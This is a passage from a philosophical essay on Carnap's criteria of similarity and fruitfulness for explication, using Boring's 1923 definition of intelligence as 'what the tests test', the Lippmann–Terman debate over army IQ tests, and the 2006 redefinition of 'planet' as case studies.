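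Their explanation is that human judgement is inconsistent and easily influenced by irrelevant details. Expert radiologists who examine the same chest X-ray on different days contradict themselves in 20% of cases. A doctor who has diagnosed a disease in one patient is more likely to diagnose it in another the same day. A formula, by contrast, always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Dutilh Novaes and Reck conclude that exactness is valuable when it helps people reason better, not for its own sake.

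They accept that these rules are not strictly explications, because the rules' main purpose isn't to form new concepts. This limits what the evidence can show. In the study of grades, the counsellors had all the information that went into the formula, and more. The formula did better because it combined the information better, not because it used a better concept of academic ability. The formula also doesn't explain why some students do well. The reading still helps in judging IQ scores, because it directs attention to what a psychologist can learn with a score that a teacher who knows the child could not learn without it.

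### Which laws count

Counting laws would be a bad measure of fruitfulness, because anyone can produce as many as they like. Carnap's definition doesn't say that the universal statements must be true. Österblom reports the philosopher Erik Olsson's remark that, if we take the definition literally, "any old universal statement will do". Adding the word "true" would not help much, because trivial truths are easy to produce. Everyone with an IQ above 120 has an IQ above 110, everyone with an IQ above 119 has an IQ above 109, and so on. Anyone who has found one real law can also divide it into seven, one for each day of the week.

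The best reply is that fruitfulness depends on connections between different concepts. The statement about 120 and 110 follows from arithmetic and doesn't connect IQ with anything else. The seven laws for the days of the week add no connections beyond those in the original law. Temperature is fruitful because it is connected with things as different as the volume of a gas, the melting of ice and the speed of chemical reactions.

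We don't need to calculate a total either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes fruitfulness as comparative, so an explicatum has to be more fruitful than the explicandum. The comparison is easy when one concept has all the connections of its rival and more. When each has connections the other lacks, we have to judge which matter more, and people may reasonably disagree.

### Judging a concept in advance

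When scientists choose a definition, they don't yet know which laws it will support. Carnap wrote only that Piscis "promised to be much more fruitful" than a concept closer to Fish. Österblom argues that if fruitfulness means producing new knowledge, we can judge it only in the long run, so it can't guide someone constructing a concept now. He thinks Carnap's version gives better guidance, because that person can aim to make the concept useful for stating possible laws and leave the testing for later.

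But possible laws are easy to state. Even with the score for "s" words and press-ups, we can hypothesize that high scorers earn more. It seems better to treat the claim that a new concept is fruitful as a prediction. Psychologists can adopt a concept on early evidence and drop it if they don't find the laws, as they did with the test concepts that Carnap mentioned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that explication is open-ended, so a better explicatum can always replace an earlier one.

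How long to wait for a concept to prove useful is a matter of judgement. Psychologists could drop a good concept too early, or keep a bad one because they have already built tests around it. This is less of a problem for IQ than for a newly proposed definition, since researchers have had more than a century to study what intelligence tests predict.

### Scientific and moral purposes

Strawson's objection to Carnap suggests that a concept may also be fruitful for one purpose but not another, though, according to Schroeder and Preston, he accepted that some concepts can serve more than one.

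Veit and Browning (2026) distinguish scientific purposes from moral ones in *Two Kinds of Conceptual Engineering*. For scientific purposes, we want concepts that help us measure and explain things, while for moral purposes, which for them include social and political ones, we want concepts that promote values such as rights, wellbeing or justice. The same method of improving a concept can therefore lead to different results.

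One of Veit and Browning's examples is disease. Some philosophers want to define it by biological facts alone, such as whether part of the body works as it should. But people can misuse a purely biological concept to discriminate against gay or transgender people by claiming that they have a dysfunction. Veit and Browning consider this a good reason not to call being gay or transgender pathological, and they doubt that one concept of disease can serve every purpose. They also cite Ian Hacking's history of the concept of child abuse, which began as the precisely defined "battered child syndrome". As people applied it to more and more kinds of mistreatment, it helped to change moral codes but became less useful for scientific generalizations.

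Animal welfare is a more hopeful case for finding one concept that suits both science and ethics. Researchers with different concepts of welfare have disagreed about whether farmers should keep pigs in sow stalls, although both sides believed they were measuring welfare. If welfare means bodily health, scientists can measure it easily, but it is hard to explain why health should matter morally in itself, and plants can be healthy too. Veit and Browning prefer to define welfare by the balance of an animal's good and bad experiences, or by how far it gets what it prefers. They think scientists can measure either and that both matter morally. A concept that suits both purposes is especially useful here because lawmakers and farmers rely on welfare research.

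Once someone has stated a purpose, whether a concept serves it is largely a question of fact, so fruitfulness isn't arbitrary. For instance, whether scientists can measure an animal's preferences doesn't depend on anyone's moral views. The philosopher Philip Kitcher goes further and holds that there is no higher standard for concepts than the purposes of inquiry, which people set and change. Österblom objects that this criterion is too broad to tell anyone how to construct a good concept.

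It therefore seems sensible to reserve "fruitful" for Carnap's purpose, which was general knowledge, and to judge a concept's moral and practical merits separately. Otherwise, someone could defend a concept that supports no laws by calling it fruitful for policy, or assume that a concept that supports many laws must also be right for policy. Brun similarly limits explication to re-engineering concepts for theoretical purposes.

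Suppose a government pays for extra teaching for every child with an IQ below 70. A child who scores 69 gets the extra teaching and a child who scores 71 does not, though a psychologist studying how scores relate to memory would treat the two scores as almost the same. No scientific law about intelligence determines where the cutoff should be, and the child who scored 71 may be struggling more.

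## How the two criteria conflict and how to choose between them

Zoologists gave up some similarity when they replaced Fish with Piscis, and they got a more fruitful concept in return. Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue that every fruitful explication involves such an exchange, because an explicatum that matched its explicandum perfectly could not teach us anything new. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

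1. A fruitful explicatum gives us results that we could not get from the explicandum alone, or could get only with much more difficulty.
2. It can do this only through some mismatch with the explicandum.
3. A mismatch is a lack of similarity.
4. So whatever makes an explicatum fruitful also makes it less similar to the explicandum, and the two criteria are in tension.

When the explicatum belongs to a formal theory, such as a system of logic, they call this problem the paradox of adequate formalization. A formal theory of valid argument has to fit most of the arguments that people already accept as valid, or it would be a theory of something else. To be needed at all, it also has to reveal something about valid argument that people didn't already know.

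This conflict resembles an older puzzle, which the philosopher C. H. Langford named the paradox of analysis in 1942. Suppose someone analyses "brother" as "male sibling". If the two expressions mean the same, the analysis seems to tell us only that a brother is a brother, but if they differ in meaning, it seems to be wrong. Carnap's method of explication avoids this dilemma because the new concept doesn't have to mean the same as the one it replaces. Dutilh Novaes and Reck think Carnap introduced explication partly as a response to the paradox, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he never gave that as his aim.

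### How much the argument proves

Strictly, the argument shows only that a fruitful explicatum can't be exactly like its explicandum. Carnap never required exact likeness. He allowed "considerable differences", so he could accept all four steps and still deny that his requirements conflict in any troubling way. A reviewer of Dutilh Novaes and Reck's paper suggested that they speak of trade-offs instead of a paradox. They replied that the conflict is stronger than a trade-off, because an explicatum must keep some similarity to the concept to count as an explicatum of it at all. But needing some similarity and some difference isn't a paradox, since a good translation of a poem also has to resemble the original and differ from it.

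The argument also seems to use "mismatch" in two senses. In a footnote, Dutilh Novaes and Reck explain that they mean the explicatum can generate knowledge that the explicandum can't. But when they discuss similarity, they ask whether the two concepts apply to roughly the same things and serve the same purposes. An explicatum can gain the extra capacity without becoming less similar in either respect. For example, people may think of an even number as a number of sweets that two children can share equally. Mathematicians define it as a number of the form 2*n*, where *n* is a whole number. The two concepts pick out the same numbers, but the definition makes it easy to prove that the square of an odd number is odd, because (2*n* + 1)² = 2(2*n*² + 2*n*) + 1. Brun likewise accepts explications in which the two concepts have the same extension, or even the same meaning. Such an explicatum can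 still be more fruitful, because explicit rules connect it to the other concepts of a theory.

Departing from ordinary usage does not guarantee that a definition will be scientifically useful. If we defined a fish as an animal whose English name begins with "w", we would include whales and wasps and exclude cod. This definition would be far from ordinary usage, and it would support no useful laws.

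We can sometimes improve a definition on both criteria at once. Suppose a psychologist first defines intelligence as reaction time, then switches to a broad test of reasoning, vocabulary and memory. The new definition is closer to what people mean, and it may well predict more too. The criteria start to conflict when we run out of such improvements. Any remaining candidate that does better on one criterion then does worse on the other, because we have already discarded those that did worse on both. How much similarity we must give up for a given gain in fruitfulness is a question of fact, and the answer for fish may be quite different from the answer for intelligence. Brun calls the two aspirations "typically antagonistic", which seems about right as long as "typically" leaves room for cases where both can improve.

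### Three rules and three candidates

Carnap wrote that an explicatum should meet his requirements "to a sufficient degree", but he didn't say what degree is sufficient or how to choose when several candidates qualify. His readers suggest different answers. Dutilh Novaes and Reck call fruitfulness "ultimately the most significant requirement", so we might give it more weight. They also insist that some similarity is indispensable, so we might set a minimum level of similarity and choose the most fruitful candidate above it. In *Working Definition*, Wang advises against stressing one requirement too much, which suggests choosing a candidate that doesn't do badly on either similarity or fruitfulness.

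These rules can lead to different definitions from the same evidence, as the following table shows with invented scores out of ten. The third candidate, sprint time, is deliberately absurd. It has nothing to do with what people call intelligence, but suppose it appears in so many laws of physiology that it scores ten for fruitfulness. The weighted sum gives fruitfulness a weight of 0.8 and similarity a weight of 0.2.

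| Candidate | Similarity | Fruitfulness | Weighted sum | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ score | 5 | 8 | 7.4 | 5 |
| "Ability to understand and learn well" | 9 | 3 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Hundred-metre sprint time | 0 | 10 | 8.0 | 0 |

IQ score gets 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.4, but sprint time gets 8.0 and ranks first. Anyone who followed this rule would have to define intelligence as the ability to run fast.

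A different weight would avoid that result. If *w* is the weight on fruitfulness, IQ score gets 5 + 3*w*, the dictionary phrase gets 9 − 6*w* and sprint time gets 10*w*. The dictionary phrase comes first when *w* is below 4/9 (about 0.44), IQ score comes first between 4/9 and 5/7 (about 0.71), and sprint time comes first above that. Someone who already favoured IQ could choose 0.6 and present that preference as the result of a calculation. Changing the weight also wouldn't fix the main fault, which is that a weighted sum allows enough fruitfulness to make up for having no similarity at all.

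Weighted sums also depend on how far apart the scores are, and we can rarely justify more than their order. Suppose a second judge keeps the original order of the candidates on each criterion, but gives IQ score a 6 for fruitfulness and the dictionary phrase a 5. With equal weights, IQ score wins 6.5 to 6.0 on the original scores, but the dictionary phrase wins 7.0 to 5.5 on the second judge's scores.

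Requiring a minimum level of similarity excludes sprint time, however many laws it appears in. If the minimum is 4, IQ score and the dictionary phrase remain, and the rule selects IQ score because it is more fruitful. If the minimum is 6, only the dictionary phrase remains. The choice therefore changes with the minimum, without any new evidence about tests or ordinary usage. Similarity above the minimum also makes no difference, so the rule would select IQ score, which scores 5 for similarity and 8 for fruitfulness, over a concept that scored 9 and 7.9, and hardly anyone would accept that choice.

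We can make the idea of balance precise by choosing the candidate whose lower score is highest. IQ score wins again, since its lower score is 5. But under this rule, a concept with two sixes would beat one that scored 5 for similarity and 10 for fruitfulness, so a large gain in fruitfulness could make no difference. The rule also works only if we can compare a 5 for similarity with a 3 for fruitfulness, although one is a judgement about language and the other about laws.

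### Defending a rule

The outcome in this example depends on the rule, so anyone who uses a rule needs to justify it on grounds other than the scores. There is a fairly good reason to require some minimum similarity, because without it a definition isn't a definition of intelligence, however many laws about running it supports. Brun makes the same point about logic. A theory that called an argument "valid" whenever certain people put it forward might be a theory of authority, but it wouldn't be a theory of validity. This reason doesn't apply to fruitfulness, because a definition of intelligence that supports no laws is still about intelligence, even though it is useless to science.

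How much of the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" a definition must cover depends on what the definition is for. A researcher studying how mental abilities are related can accept a definition that covers little of it, as long as nobody takes the results to apply to everything people call intelligence. A parent who wants to know whether a child is intelligent in the ordinary sense needs a definition that covers much more.

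It may also be better to set the floor with cases than with a number. Brun does this for hardness in minerals, where any definition that makes diamond soft fails, whatever its other merits. The definition should also apply to all minerals, which matters more to mineralogists than precision, and they don't expect it to explain anything. The scratch test meets these conditions well, apart from a small problem with minerals that scratch more easily in one direction than in another. Someone defining intelligence could similarly reject any definition that makes the capable farmer who cannot read unintelligent. This would rule out the written test without anyone having to decide whether to score it 4 or 5.

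Such conditions are more convincing if the definer states them in advance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, for listing the theorems that his 1884 definition of "number" should satisfy only when he came to prove some of them. The conditions may also be too strict. If we required at least 6 on both criteria, none of the three candidates would pass. We would then have to relax the conditions or do without an exact definition for now.

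For candidates that do pass, we still have to weigh the rest by judgement. Brun doubts that we can usually state the relative weights both exactly and non-arbitrarily, and he regards this as a general problem in assessing theories, not one specific to explication. The purpose of the definition at least narrows the choice. For the researcher interested in how abilities are related, the dictionary phrase is a poor candidate even though it scores 9 for similarity, because there is no agreed way to measure how well someone understands and learns.

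### The vote on Pluto

Astronomers faced this kind of choice when they redefined "planet" in 2006. The International Astronomical Union considered a draft that required only an orbit around the Sun and a nearly round shape. Pluto meets both conditions, and so does Eris, one of the newly discovered bodies that had prompted the debate. The members voted for a version that also requires a planet to have cleared its neighbourhood, which neither Pluto nor Eris has done.

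The draft matched earlier usage on all nine accepted planets and the adopted definition on only eight, so by that count the astronomers chose the less similar definition. But their category arguably fits better with what they know about the solar system, since the eight planets dominate their orbits and Pluto doesn't. The case for greater fruitfulness still wasn't overwhelming, because roundness is also scientifically interesting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the new definition a "largely unproblematic" explication, which seems too generous.

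The astronomers Gibor Basri and Michael Brown, whose discoveries helped cause the dispute over Pluto, wrote that "either tradition or logical consistency must be abandoned". The philosopher Slater replies that astronomers could have kept Pluto as a planet without contradiction if they had adjusted other claims about the solar system. For example, they could have accepted Eris as a planet too and given up the claim that there are only nine. Consistency ruled out some combinations of claims but still allowed more than one definition.

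There are three ways to avoid choosing one definition for everything: splitting the concept being defined into several, giving the new concept a new name, or adjusting concept and theory together. Each has a drawback, and the planet case illustrates all of them.

### Splitting the concept

When a word covers several concepts, we can define each separately, as Carnap did with "probability". He thought it was futile to argue over which of its two meanings was right, because science needs both. In *Planets, pluralism, and conceptual lineage*, Brusse argues that "planet" also covers at least two concepts, each with its own scientific uses. A geologist who studies how large bodies form layers may want a concept that includes Pluto, while an astronomer who calculates how bodies disturb one another's orbits may want one that excludes it.

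Mag Uidhir and Magnus, in *Art Concept Pluralism*, propose the same treatment for "art". Philosophers have long disagreed about how to define art, and whether it can be defined, but both sides have assumed that there is a single concept. Mag Uidhir and Magnus take biology as their model. Zoologists often define a species by which animals can breed with one another. This definition doesn't work for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing, so microbiologists use other species concepts. Biologists don't have to settle on one of these concepts, and perhaps philosophers don't have to settle on a single concept of art.

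If we split a term into several concepts, we can no longer ask a single shared question. A schoolbook, for example, could not give the number of planets without specifying which kind. We may also lose sight of how the senses are related. Aristotle noticed that we call some things healthy because they preserve health, such as a diet, and others because they are signs of it, such as a complexion. A list of separate senses would leave out that both have to do with the health of a body. Splitting also doesn't remove the conflict between the criteria, because each new concept still needs a definition, which may again have to give up some similarity for the sake of fruitfulness.

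### Coining a new term

A scientist can also coin a new word instead of redefining the old one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes explications, which are constrained by a word's earlier usage, from introductions, which aren't. A botanist who discovers a new species can name it freely because the name has no earlier use. Similarly, if psychologists use only the name *g* for what different mental tests have in common, they don't have to explain how well it fits the word "intelligence".

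In the planet case, astronomers kept the word "planet" for their new concept and used another term for Pluto, which they had left out. They now call it a dwarf planet, which sounds like a kind of planet but isn't one under the 2006 definition. They could instead have marked the new concept with a subscript. The encyclopedia suggests reading Frege's definition of the number one this way, as a definition of "1" with a subscript F, so that nobody confuses it with the everyday numeral. Subscripts work in print, but people would soon drop them in conversation.

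The main drawback of a new term is that it leaves the old question unanswered. Suppose a psychologist finds that a training course raises *g*, and a school asks whether the course makes its pupils more intelligent. If the psychologist declines to answer, the school learns less than it hoped. If the psychologist argues that *g* is close enough to what the school means by intelligence, similarity to ordinary usage matters as much as it would have without the new term. Coining a term therefore works best for people who don't intend to return to the old question.

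### Adjusting concept and theory together

Splitting and renaming both treat the everyday concept as fixed. Goodman described a different procedure, which the political philosopher John Rawls later named reflective equilibrium. Goodman's subject was logic, where we have general rules and opinions about particular arguments. We change a rule if it leads to an argument we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an argument if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. We continue until the rules and the opinions agree.

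Brun gives an example of how the two criteria can conflict. A rule of classical logic lets us add any condition to an "if" sentence. The rule takes us from "If I put sugar in this tea, it will taste fine" to "If I put sugar and diesel oil in this tea, it will taste fine". Most people would say that the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. We can give up the rule, or accept the inference as valid, perhaps because the rule belongs to a simple theory that works well elsewhere. We can also keep both the rule and our opinion by saying that the logician's "if" means something different from the everyday "if".

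Brun uses this procedure to improve on Carnap's two-step account. In practice we often learn what we meant only by trying out a definition and seeing what goes wrong. Slater's point about Pluto is consistent with this, since astronomers could revise their idea of a planet, their list of planets or their other claims about the solar system. Likewise, a psychologist whose test gives a capable farmer a low score can change the test, give up the theory that one ability underlies performance on all the items, or conclude that the farmer's success comes from something other than intelligence.

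The procedure doesn't guarantee a single result, because people who start from the same opinions may revise different ones. Brun also admits that we still need an account of how much weight each opinion and each principle should have. People who use the procedure therefore still have to decide how much similarity to give up for fruitfulness, but they do so in many small decisions instead of one large one. In practice, if psychologists keep changing a test to fit their latest idea of intelligence, they also can't easily compare this year's scores with those from thirty years ago.

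Ordinary usage may also change in response to the scientific concept, as it has with warmth and temperature. Many people who have never studied zoology now deny that a whale is a fish, so Piscis is closer to everyday usage today than when zoologists first adopted it. But zoologists could not have cited this later change as a reason for adopting it, because people would probably have got used to a worse definition too if schools had taught it for long enough.

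## Boring's argument that intelligence is what the tests test

The best-known definition of intelligence as what the tests test comes from a short article that Boring published in *The New Republic*, a political weekly, on 6 June 1923. Jenkins and Paterson (1961) reprinted it in *Studies in individual differences*, which is why some authors cite it as "Boring 1961". Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, cites it this way, with pages 210–214, and says that half a century has passed since Boring proposed the view, when more than a century has. The 1961 date also makes Boring look like a follower of operationalism, which the physicist Percy Bridgman set out only in 1927.

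### The army tests and the alarm over "mental age"

During the First World War, psychologists working for the United States Army tested more than 1.7 million soldiers. According to Arnold-Forster's *Democracy and Expertise in the Lippmann-Terman Controversy*, the psychologists converted the scores of white draftees into an average mental age of 13.08 years, and other writers applied this figure to Americans in general. The psychologist William McDougall took the results as proof that heredity determines intelligence. Lothrop Stoddard, a white supremacist, used them to argue for rule by a racially pure elite. Many people wondered whether a nation of fourteen-year-olds could govern itself.

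The journalist Walter Lippmann answered in six articles for *The New Republic*, beginning on 25 October 1922 with *The Mental Age of Americans*. The website History Matters reprints the series in *Debunking Intelligence Experts*. Lippmann pointed out that the average adult can't be less intelligent than the average adult, so Stoddard might as well have written that "the average mile was three quarters of a mile long". Terman had based the adult standard mainly on the results of 400 adults, plus 32 high-school pupils. When 1.7 million soldiers fell below that standard, the sensible conclusion was that the standard was wrong.

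Lippmann was just as scornful of the finding that only 4.5% of soldiers had earned an A, for "very superior intelligence". The army wanted about 5% of its recruits for officer training, so its psychologists had chosen the number of questions and the time limits so that no more than 5% of an average group would finish. More time would have produced more A men, so the percentage reflected how hard the army had made its test rather than how many Americans were talented.

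### Lippmann's athletic test

In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, his third article, Lippmann (1922) imagined a committee that has an hour to measure the athletic ability of everyone, including boxers, marathon runners, billiard players and Babe Ruth. The committee settles on a short sprint, a jump or two, throwing a ball at a target, hitting a punching machine, tackling a dummy and a little clock golf. It finds that champions generally do better than unskilled athletes.

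Lippmann accepted that such a test might give some clue to athletic ability. To prove this, the committee would have to show that people who did well on the test also did well in athletics. A tidy distribution of scores would not be enough, since a tester could get much the same curve by flipping coins for each child and counting the heads.

Lippmann then looked at the testers' evidence. The army's Alpha test, for men who could read English, had a correlation of 0.80 with its Beta test, for men who could not. But Lippmann noted that the existing tests were much alike and came from a common stock, so they might all favour people who are good at newspaper puzzles. Terman had found correlations of only 0.45 between IQ and school work, and 0.48 between IQ and teachers' judgements of intelligence. Lippmann didn't hold these figures against the tests, because teachers make mistakes too. He thought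 the best evidence would be success in adult life, but the oldest children Terman had tested were still only 22 to 24. He concluded that the tests measured some genuine capacity, but that nobody knew whether it was more than a capacity to pass tests.

In a note at the end of his essay, Boring wrote that it was not a reply to Lippmann's "latest series", which appeared after he had written the essay. If he meant the six articles of 1922, he wrote the essay more than seven months before it was published. But Lippmann was still writing against the testers in May 1923, when *The Century Magazine* printed his *A Defense of Education*, so Boring may have meant something later. In that case he could have known about the athletic test, though he doesn't mention it.

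### From stable scores to a definition

Boring begins with observations and draws his definition from them. With two unstated steps filled in (the fourth and the reason in the fifth), the argument runs as follows:

1. People differ widely in their scores on an intelligence test.
2. If they take it again, they can't change their scores much, however hard they try.
3. A different intelligence test shows approximately the same differences among them.
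4. So the tests measure some capacity that people have in different degrees.
5. A rigorous discussion has to start from the tests, because so far we know this capacity only through them.
6. So we should define measurable intelligence as the capacity to do well on the tests, "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition".

The first three steps support the fourth quite well. If scores were mostly luck, people's results wouldn't agree from one test to the next. Lippmann accepted this, so he and Boring hardly disagreed about the data.

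None of this shows that the capacity should be called "intelligence". Adults also differ in height, their heights stay much the same from one measurement to the next, and two tape measures put them in the same order, but height isn't intelligence. The tests are called intelligence tests because their makers hoped to measure intelligence. Lippmann's committee could likewise define athletic ability as what the athletic test tests. That definition would be exact, but it would give the committee no reason to think that someone who beats Babe Ruth at clock golf and dummy-tackling is the better athlete.

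The fifth step is plausible for a limited purpose. Boring called his definition "the only point of departure for a rigorous discussion of the tests", and a discussion of the tests does have to start with them. But someone discussing intelligence could start with teachers' ratings or people's achievements at work. These might be worse places to start, though Boring doesn't compare them with the tests.

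### Concessions about the word

Boring admitted that his definition was much narrower than the ordinary meaning of "intelligence", and he wished that psychologists had chosen a more technical term. But "the damage is done", he wrote, and using the word need cause no harm as long as everyone remembers the narrow meaning.

The rest of the essay gives good reasons to doubt that newspaper readers would remember a special sense of "intelligence". Boring complained that psychologists tended to forget how much of the mind the tests leave out. They called a test result a "mental age" and its rise in childhood "mental growth", as if intelligence were the whole mind. Taken literally, these terms implied that the average adult had stopped growing mentally at fourteen. Boring thought nothing could be more untrue, because people presumably go on gaining skill and knowledge all their lives. If "mental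 age" could mislead psychologists who used it every day, newspaper readers were unlikely to do better with "intelligence".

Boring thought the alarm over Americans' average mental age of fourteen was misplaced. He wrote that Americans were a nation of twenty-year-olds in height, and nobody worried about that. Psychologists had previously put the average mental age at about sixteen without upsetting anyone. He argued that the new figure meant only that one capacity peaks in adolescence.

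The army results could not show even that. If children in 1920 had better schooling than the soldiers had received, the average soldier might have kept improving until he was eighteen and still scored no higher than a fourteen-year-old of 1920.

### Intelligence as power

Boring suggested thinking of intelligence as something like power in physics, which is the amount of work done in a given time. A 600-watt motor can lift a load in half the time a 300-watt motor takes. In this analogy, a special ability, such as arithmetic, is like a machine that uses the power for a particular purpose. A machine can't run without power, and we can see power at work only through a machine, so Boring thought it pointless to ask which was more important.

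He used the comparison to answer the common complaint that timed tests are unfair to people who work slowly but accurately. In his view these people have less power and so "have to go up the hill on low gear", though they still reach the top. If they also make fewer mistakes on the way, he considered this a special ability and not intelligence as the tests test it.

The army had some competent surgeons with low test scores, and Boring said that nobody questioned their value. He took their scores to mean only that they had become competent relatively late, but he offered no evidence that they had. Perhaps surgery depends very little on what the tests measure, and they had learned it as fast as anyone else.

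The comparison also depends on speed being part of intelligence, which is the point in dispute. Suppose one man answers 30 of 40 questions in twenty minutes and 32 in an hour, while another answers 22 in twenty minutes and 38 in an hour. The first is more intelligent by the short test and the second by the long one. Boring could prefer the short test because it measures something like power, but his only evidence that intelligence is like power was that most tests have time limits. As Lippmann had noticed, the army set its time limits to get the right number of officers.

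### Heredity and the age of five

Most of the prominent testers believed that intelligence is inherited and unchangeable. Lippmann (1922) called this a dogma in his fourth article, *The Abuse of the Tests*, and warned that it would lead to a caste system. In his fifth article, also in the History Matters collection, he addressed one of Terman's arguments for the belief. Terman had found that the correlation between children's IQs and their social class fell from 0.43 at ages five to eight to 0.29 at ages twelve to fourteen. He reasoned that if the home really affected IQ, the correlation should rise as the effect built up. Lippmann replied that the home is an infant's whole world but only part of a twelve-year-old's, so we would expect the correlation to fall if surroundings matter.

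Boring was more cautious about heredity than Terman. He wrote that nobody could settle the question without correlations between parents and their children, and that people might inherit only a tendency, as with some diseases. Other testers relied on the histories of families such as the Jukes and the Kallikaks, in which "feeble-mindedness" seemed to run for generations. Boring pointed out that the children in these families had also grown up in bad surroundings. He wrote that anyone who blamed a low score entirely on a man's ancestors was "not stating an irrefutable fact".

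Yet Boring was confident that intelligence is largely predetermined by age five, whether by heredity, conditions in the womb or early childhood. He reasoned that the tests become fairly accurate at about that age, and that children afterwards keep roughly the same rank among children their age.

This doesn't follow. Two children may keep the same relative positions from five to fifteen because one goes to good schools throughout and the other to bad ones. The stable difference between them would then depend on their schooling after age five. To find out whether a child's position can change, someone would have to change the schooling and see. In his last article, *The Future for the Tests*, Lippmann (1922) had already warned testers against mistaking a constant statistical position in large groups for constant intelligence. Boring's claim about five-year-olds also falls short of the standard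 he set at the end of his essay, where he asked for more observation and less inference.

### Two definitions in one essay

Boring first defines intelligence as the capacity to do well on an intelligence test. A few paragraphs later, he describes it as a "common factor", much like Spearman's *g*. Tests such as the army's combine several short tests of arithmetic, verbal relations and so on. The special abilities behind these short tests are unrelated to one another, so Boring supposes that they cancel out in the total score and leave only the common factor. If they did cancel out, the two definitions would always agree.

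But "unrelated" means only that people who are strong in one special ability are no more likely than others to be strong in the next. Any one person's strengths and weaknesses can still add up to more or less than zero. In the invented example below, each test score is the sum of the common factor and one special ability.

| | Common factor | Arithmetic ability | Verbal ability | Logical ability | Total of three tests |
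|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 10 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 24 |
| David | 9 | +2 | 0 | +1 | 30 |

David is more intelligent by the first definition because he does better on the test, but Clara is more intelligent by the second because she has more of the common factor. The two definitions rank people differently less often as the number of tests grows. If each short test correlates 0.7 with the common factor, the total of four tests correlates about 0.89 with it and the total of eight about 0.94, though no finite number of such tests brings the correlation to 1.

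The definitions also differ on coaching. A child who has memorised the answers to a particular test will do well on it, and so counts as more intelligent than before by the first definition but not by the second.

The slogan "intelligence is what the tests test" fits both definitions, so it hides the difference between them. Similarly, "what a thermometer measures" could mean the height of the mercury or the temperature that makes it rise. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, draw a similar distinction between two statistical models. In one, which is closer to Boring's first definition, intelligence is a weighted total of test scores, so choosing different tests gives a different concept. In the other, which is closer to his second, intelligence is a common cause of the scores, which any suitable set of tests could measure.

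Some of what Boring wrote makes sense only with the second definition. He said that "there is no such thing as a test for pure intelligence", because every test also involves some special ability. But if intelligence were just the capacity to do well on a given test, that test would measure only intelligence and luck. On the most charitable reading, he starts with the first definition and moves to the second once he has seen how the tests correlate. That is reasonable, but he never tells the reader that the definition has changed.

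### Sixty percent or thirty-six

Boring planned to find out more about intelligence by correlating test scores with other capacities. If the correlation was 0.6, he wrote, we would not be far wrong to think of the capacity as 60 percent intelligence and 40 percent special ability.

By the usual measure, the share of intelligence is only 36 percent. Statisticians measure the spread of scores by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, and the share of variance that two measures have in common is the square of their correlation. Suppose that intelligence and a special ability are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. A capacity that has a correlation of 0.6 with intelligence and otherwise depends only on the special ability is then

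capacity = 0.6 × intelligence + 0.8 × special ability.

Its variance is 0.6² + 0.8² = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Intelligence accounts for 36 percent of the variance and the special ability for 64 percent, so the special ability matters more, the opposite of what Boring concluded. Intelligence would account for 60 percent only if the correlation were about 0.77. The error is larger for weaker correlations. Terman's figure of 0.45 for school work would make it 45 percent intelligence by Boring's rule, but only about 20 percent by the usual one.

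His rule does work in one special case. Suppose intelligence is the common factor, and the test and the other capacity depend on it equally. Since their correlations with the factor must multiply to 0.6, each is about 0.77, and the factor accounts for 60 percent of the variance in each. But Boring can't use this defence, because he thought that special abilities cancel out in the total score. The score would then be practically the same as the common factor, which would again account for 36 percent of the variance in the other capacity.

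### Permanent, provisional or a trade

Many readers have taken the slogan as a permanent definition. Van der Maas and colleagues report that the first thing psychology students learn about intelligence is that Boring's definition is silly. The historian Verhaegh, in *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, takes it more seriously and writes that Boring "equated intelligence with the operations we use to measure it". He calls the position "proto-operationism" because it came before Bridgman's book. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, also finds elements of operationalism in the essay, but sees significant differences from Bridgman. One difference is that, strictly, Bridgman held that different measuring procedures define different concepts, whereas Boring took the agreement between tests as a sign that they had something in common.

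Boring's later career probably encouraged readers to treat his definition as permanent, by leading them to read his 1934 views back into his 1923 argument. In 1934, according to Verhaegh, he discussed Bridgman's book at length in a graduate seminar, and he seems to have coined the word "operationism", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) notes.

Boring's essay fits much better with reading his definition as provisional. He wrote that we must define intelligence by the tests "at the start", and he expected observation to extend the definition. The philosopher Uljana Feest, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that psychologists who gave operational definitions were "partially and temporarily specifying their usage" of a concept. She was writing about later psychologists, but her description also fits Boring.

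Chen interprets the essay with Carnap's criteria and concludes that Boring was willing to give up some similarity to the everyday meaning for scientific fruitfulness. This describes the result fairly, since Boring gave up most of the everyday meaning and ended with a list of general statements about what remained, for example that it develops mostly in childhood. It describes his reasons less accurately. The passage Chen quotes in support, about a "rigorous discussion", has more to do with exactness than with laws. Boring also didn't think that science had to give up the everyday meaning, since it could have used a technical term instead. Chen's reading is compatible with the view that the definition was provisional, and Chen also quotes the sentence about extending it.

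So the text supports treating the definition as a provisional starting point, but observation could extend it only by showing that a new measure correlated with the common factor. Without that evidence, Boring would not count an animal's performance in a maze as a test of intelligence. By the same rule, the correlation of 0.80 between Alpha and Beta would allow psychologists to extend the definition to people who can't read, including the capable farmer. But if giving good advice correlated only 0.2 with test scores, Boring would have to call it almost entirely a special ability, even if everyone in the village considered it the clearest sign of the farmer's intelligence.

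## Objections to defining a concept by its test, and the replies

Boring defined one concept by its tests, and in 1927 Bridgman proposed treating every concept in physics in much the same way. His laboratory work at Harvard gave him a practical reason. He produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before, and the existing gauges all broke down, so he couldn't say what pressure he had reached until he found new ways of measuring it. He also admired Einstein for seeing that we can't say whether two distant events happen at the same time until we have specified how to check.

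### From Bridgman to Boring's slogan

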